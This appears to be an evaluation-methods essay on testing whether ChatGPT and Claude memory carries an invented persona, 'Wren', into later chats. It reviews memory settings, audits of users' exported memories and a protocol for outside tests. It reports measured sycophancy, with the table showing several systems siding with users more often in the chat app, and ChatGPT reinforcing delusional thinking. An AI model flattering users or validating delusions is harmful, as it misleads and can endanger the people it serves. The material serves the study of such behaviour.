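When OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in 2024, it told users that temporary chats would not use it. Users now have to choose between a personalised and an unpersonalised temporary chat before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anyone who repeats an older study and follows its instruction to "use a temporary chat" could therefore run the memory-off baseline with memory on.

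Claude's incognito chats, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 as "a clean slate", still let Claude see the user's preferences and custom styles, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. A description of Wren in the preferences would therefore reach every incognito chat. Anthropic doesn't say there whether Claude can search past chats from an incognito one, so a tester should also turn off past-chat search.

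OpenAI may use limited context from earlier ChatGPT conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory and personalisation are off, and users can't disable this. A probe about an ordinary cough is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one about chest pain or suicidal thoughts might. Comparing the two memory-off cells of the 2×2 design would reveal any large effect of this context.

A personalised temporary chat reads memory without writing to it, so a tester can send several probes to one ChatGPT account without one probe altering the memory for the next. This does much of what a fork does in the laboratory, although the background process may still revise the memory between probes. Claude has no equivalent among these controls, because each one that stops writing also stops reading. Some ChatGPT users can also switch between the newer memory and the older list of saved memories,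 which lets a tester compare two memory designs within one product.

For their audit, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) turned off the personalisation settings in Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. They could not turn off Gemini's web search and had to ask the model not to use it. They don't break down what each Gemini setting disables, so their audit shows that a tester can request a run with memory off, but not what remains active during it.

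### What the companies report about their own tests

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's new memory architecture in June 2026, it described tests of three aims: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences, and keeping memories up to date. The tests compare the 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores for the 2025 and 2026 systems. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%.

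None of the three aims concerns the assistant's own character. Persona carryover could count as a success under the second, because the preferences OpenAI wants the system to follow include instructions about how ChatGPT should respond. If the user said "Stay as Wren from now on", an assistant that answered the cough question as Wren two days later would be following a stored instruction. Better adherence to preferences may therefore mean more carryover, at least for personas that a user explicitly requested. This is an inference from OpenAI's definition, since the scores do not measure persona carryover.

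Anthropic says on its help page that it evaluates memory to help keep users safe, but gives no results there.

### What ChatGPT has saved about real users

Researchers can also study memory extraction through data exports. European data protection law (the GDPR) entitles people to a copy of their data, which researchers can ask them to donate. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed donations from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. They searched for messages from the "bio" tool, which writes saved memories, and traced each one back to the user message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

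Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", so they would have missed "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" and counted some messages that used those words for another reason. But the share is so low that a better search would be unlikely to change the conclusion that ChatGPT wrote most of these notes without being asked. A user therefore wouldn't have to ask it to remember Wren.

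In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined a larger collection of about 1,200 exports, which contained 12,112 memories from 766 users. GPT-5 labelled each memory, and only 0.6% showed any sign of an explicit request. Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that took a few hours and may contain errors. The two audits also measured requests differently, so the gap between 4% and 0.6% doesn't show that the product changed.

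Neither audit's categories show how often an entry concerns the assistant's manner or persona. Garimella reports that about 65% of entries contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. That group includes "User wants concise replies, preferably with bullet points", which is about the assistant's manner, but also "User is building a React app with TanStack Query". Dash and colleagues sorted entries by type of personal data and by the mental state they record, so a wish for warmer replies would probably count as a desire, as would a wish to change careers.

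Someone with access to the exports could count the entries that give the assistant a name or a character, but that count alone wouldn't show how often ChatGPT saves personas. If 12 of the 12,112 entries named a persona, ChatGPT might rarely save personas, or few users might ever induce one. It would be more useful to measure the share of persona conversations that left such an entry, which requires reading the conversations as well.

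Both audits cover only the older saved memories, so they can't show whether the newer background process would keep more of Wren.

A company's description of its assistant's memory does not reliably indicate what the memory contains. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT avoids saving sensitive details unless the user asks, but Dash and colleagues classified 7% of entries as special-category data under the GDPR, such as religion and sexual orientation. Most of those entries concerned health. The 7% figure is approximate because GPT-4o did the classifying, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample.

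### The chat interface is not the API

Testing through the API, which developers' programs use to send requests to a model, avoids many of these difficulties. A researcher can put a note about Wren in the system prompt and repeat the question a thousand times. Two audits published in 2026, both run without memory, show why the result may not apply to the product.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how far ChatGPT reinforces delusional and conspiratorial thinking within one conversation. Each conversation started from one of 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and another model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the chat interface and the API, which made 56 conversations. For the chat interface, research assistants copied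 every message by hand into temporary chats. Two human graders scored each answer from 1 to 3 for any of four negative behaviours, including sycophancy and delusion reinforcement, and four positive ones, including pushback and suggestions to seek help.

ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the interface. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference and behaved somewhat worse in the interface. An API test would therefore have overstated the problem for ChatGPT-4o and understated it for ChatGPT-5, so no single correction could convert API results into chat interface results.

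ChatGPT-5's behaviour through the API also changed over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with a run of the same 14 openings from August. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's API results barely changed between the two dates. A difference in the test set-up should have affected both models, so OpenAI probably changed what it served under the ChatGPT-5 name.

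The audit had just 14 conversations in each condition, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. It also left out claims of consciousness, which the benchmark it was based on had scored. Those would have been the closest measure to Wren's claimed feelings.

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on standard tests. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems from the three companies, through both the chat interface and the closest matching API model. The benchmarks covered general ability, social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy. The researchers repeated every question five times between March and May 2026, using a fresh browser profile each time and sending the question to the interface and the API within seconds of each other.

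The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). It was also more consistent, with two runs of the same question receiving the same mark 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the interface. Those gaps are modest, but the gap on the sycophancy benchmark was much larger. Each item in that benchmark pairs a story about a personal conflict with a version that reverses the moral roles, and a model loses the point if it sides with the storyteller both times. The table gives the share of pairs in which each system sided with the storyteller both times, calculated from Wang and colleagues' reported scores.

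| System | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 29.4% |

With memory off, six of the seven systems were more sycophantic in the chat interface than through the API. The difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 28 points, larger than the 25-point carryover in the invented Wren example. A researcher who compared Haiku with simulated memory through the API against Haiku in the app could not tell whether a difference came from memory or from something else the app adds.

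Copying the app's settings into the API request may not close the gap. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the system prompts for the five systems for which they were available, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning affected only one of the combinations they tried. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies may have served different versions of the models in the app and the API.

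### Why simulated memory does not settle the question

An API test can still measure a memory effect properly by comparing a request that includes a note about Wren with one that does not, since both run under the same API conditions. But the size of the effect may differ in the app. Haiku already sides with the user in 56% of pairs in the app, compared with 27% through the API, so that rate has less room to rise. The app's instructions could also make the model ignore such notes or rely on them more.

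The note is also a guess, because the tester has to decide what ChatGPT would have written about Wren, whether it would have retrieved the note for a question about a cough, and how it would have presented it. Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's saved memories, and the imitations had a semantic similarity of about 60% to the real ones. At that level, one version of a note could be an instruction to be Wren and the other a record that she once appeared.

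Hosted memory services such as those tested in MIST are closer to a real product because they actually extract memories, but testing them shows how those services behave, not how ChatGPT or Claude does. An API test is narrower but still useful, since it shows whether a given model would act as Wren if it received this text.

The same caution applies to the scoring. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions to logged-out chatbots, three times each. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. If a rubric counted personal preferences as signs of Wren, most of ChatGPT's answers that recommended a product would score as Wren with no memory involved. For 21% of the questions, ChatGPT stated a preference in some of its three answers but not in others.

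### Blaming a feature without a control

An online exchange about Claude shows how easily users can blame memory for a change in an assistant's behavior. One user had noticed more sycophancy and suspected the feature that lets Claude refer to past chats. Another was surprised because they thought Claude searched old chats only on request. The first user conceded that the sample was small and that someone with the feature turned off had also noticed sycophancy.

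That last observation is an accidental baseline with memory off, and it counts against the explanation. But it doesn't rule out memory as a cause, because it came from a different person with different conversations. Sycophancy could also be common without memory and still increase with it.

The participants also disagreed about what the feature did. Anthropic's documentation described search on request and a separate function that generated memory from earlier chats, but the user who looked this up could not find the setting for viewing that memory. A third participant pointed out that loading parts of old conversations into the context could change Claude's behaviour in any case. They could all have been right if the feature worked differently on different accounts. They would have learned more from asking the same question several times on the same day, with the feature on and off, than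 from the documentation.

### A protocol for ordinary accounts

A workable test starts with pairs of new accounts that have the same plan, country and settings, and no custom instructions. A coin toss decides which account in each pair has the Wren conversation and which has an ordinary one about doctors. The two conversations should take place at about the same time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the ChatGPT phone apps have been able to keep two accounts signed in since 30 October 2026, each with its own memory, which makes the pairs easier to manage.

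Companies may test different versions of a product on different accounts without disclosing it. The coin toss spreads such differences between the groups, though with ten pairs they could still be unbalanced by chance. A new account's memory also contains almost nothing except the test. After two years of use, a memory would hold hundreds of other notes that could be retrieved instead of those about Wren, so the protocol probably overstates how often she would return for an established user.

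The number of accounts is the main constraint on an outside test and will usually keep it small. Wang and colleagues used 11 in total and limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. With 100 Wren accounts and 100 neutral ones, a 20-message first session and two probes each, the test needs 4,400 messages, or about 88 hours at that pace. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automating the work may breach a company's terms of service, and doing it by hand takes far longer.

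Reusing accounts would save money, but memories from one run could affect the next. On Claude, a tester could reset memory between runs, which permanently deletes all memories, or give each induction its own project, which has a separate memory space. Claude's chat search may still return old chats unless the tester deletes them or turns search off. On ChatGPT, a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. If the user turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats, information from them may take up to 30 days to disappear.

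#### Planting a marker

The marker, here a dog called Biscuit, should come up in passing in both first sessions. Once it appears in the memory settings, asking what name to put on the dog's collar tests whether the system can also retrieve it.

A single marker may go missing even when memory works. In OpenAI's own tests the new system recalled 82.8% of facts, which suggests that about one marker in six would be lost. With three markers, the chance of losing all of them would be about 0.5% if the failures were independent. They probably aren't, since all three would be missing if the system had not yet processed the session, which is the problem the markers should detect.

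If the assistant recalls Biscuit, that doesn't show that it also kept Wren, or that it used memory to answer the cough question. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when it is likely to improve the answer. The tester should ask about the dog after the cough question, or in a separate chat, so that a friendly reply about Biscuit doesn't influence the medical advice.

#### Interleaving the memory-on and memory-off runs

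The tester then asks about the cough with memory on and with memory off, in random order and within minutes of each other, because the company may update the assistant during the study. Suppose a tester finishes all the memory-off runs in the first week and the memory-on runs in the second, and between them an update raises the rate of relaxed advice about coughs from 10% to 25% in every condition. The tester would measure a memory effect of 15 percentage points that doesn't exist. If half of each kind of run came before the update and half after it, both rates would average 17.5% and the difference would be zero.

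On ChatGPT, testers can compare a personalised temporary chat with an unpersonalised one. Neither adds to memory, so their order doesn't affect what is stored. Turning personalisation off also turns off custom instructions and plugins, so the test accounts should have no custom instructions and no connected plugins. People normally ask about a cough in a regular chat, and ChatGPT may not use memory in the same way in a temporary one. Sending a final probe in a regular chat would help to check this.

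On Claude, the memory-off run should come first, in an incognito chat, which leaves nothing in memory or for later searches to find. The memory-on run has to be a regular chat. Claude may save something from that chat, so only the first memory-on run on each account is clean. The tester therefore can't randomize the order of the runs, but can alternate accounts so that memory-on and memory-off runs from different accounts fall in the same hour.

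#### Editing the memory

Claude users can edit the text of a memory topic, and the change applies to every later conversation. A tester can therefore experiment on stored memories without direct access to the memory system. The tester could probe an account where the Wren persona was induced, delete the sentence about Wren from the topic, and probe again. If the persona disappears there but remains in accounts where the tester deleted an unrelated sentence, the sentence about Wren was probably responsible. The tester could also add an accurate note about Wren to an account with no earlier exposure to her and see whether the persona appears.

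Anthropic also offers an experimental feature for exporting and importing memory. A tester could export the memory from one Wren account and import it into ten new ones, which would come close to forking the store. The import may rewrite the text, so the tester should compare the topics in the new accounts with those in the original. As with any fork, the ten accounts would share one induction and count as one observation. Search of past chats has to be off in all these tests, or Claude might find the original session after the tester has deleted the note.

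#### Replaying the memory through the API

The last step is to copy the stored text and send the closest API model the same question with and without it. Claude's data exports include its memory. For ChatGPT, the tester can copy the saved memories and the summary, which may be incomplete.

The replay can narrow down the possible causes of a result in the app. If Wren appears in both places, the stored text is enough to produce her, at least in the API model. If she appears only in the app, the cause might be the app's instructions, a different model, or past chats missing from the copied text. If she appears only in the API, the app may not have retrieved the note, or its instructions may have kept the model in its usual character. Because the app and the API differ even without memory, the tester should compare the size of the memory effect in each rather than the raw rates.

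The replay can't recover the exact text the app gave the model, but there may soon be another way to get it in Europe. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and gives researchers access to some data. It isn't clear whether that access could cover the memory text behind individual answers, even for test accounts whose owners agree to it. If it did, a tester could read what the model had received with the cough question instead of inferring it from the detail about a dog called Biscuit.
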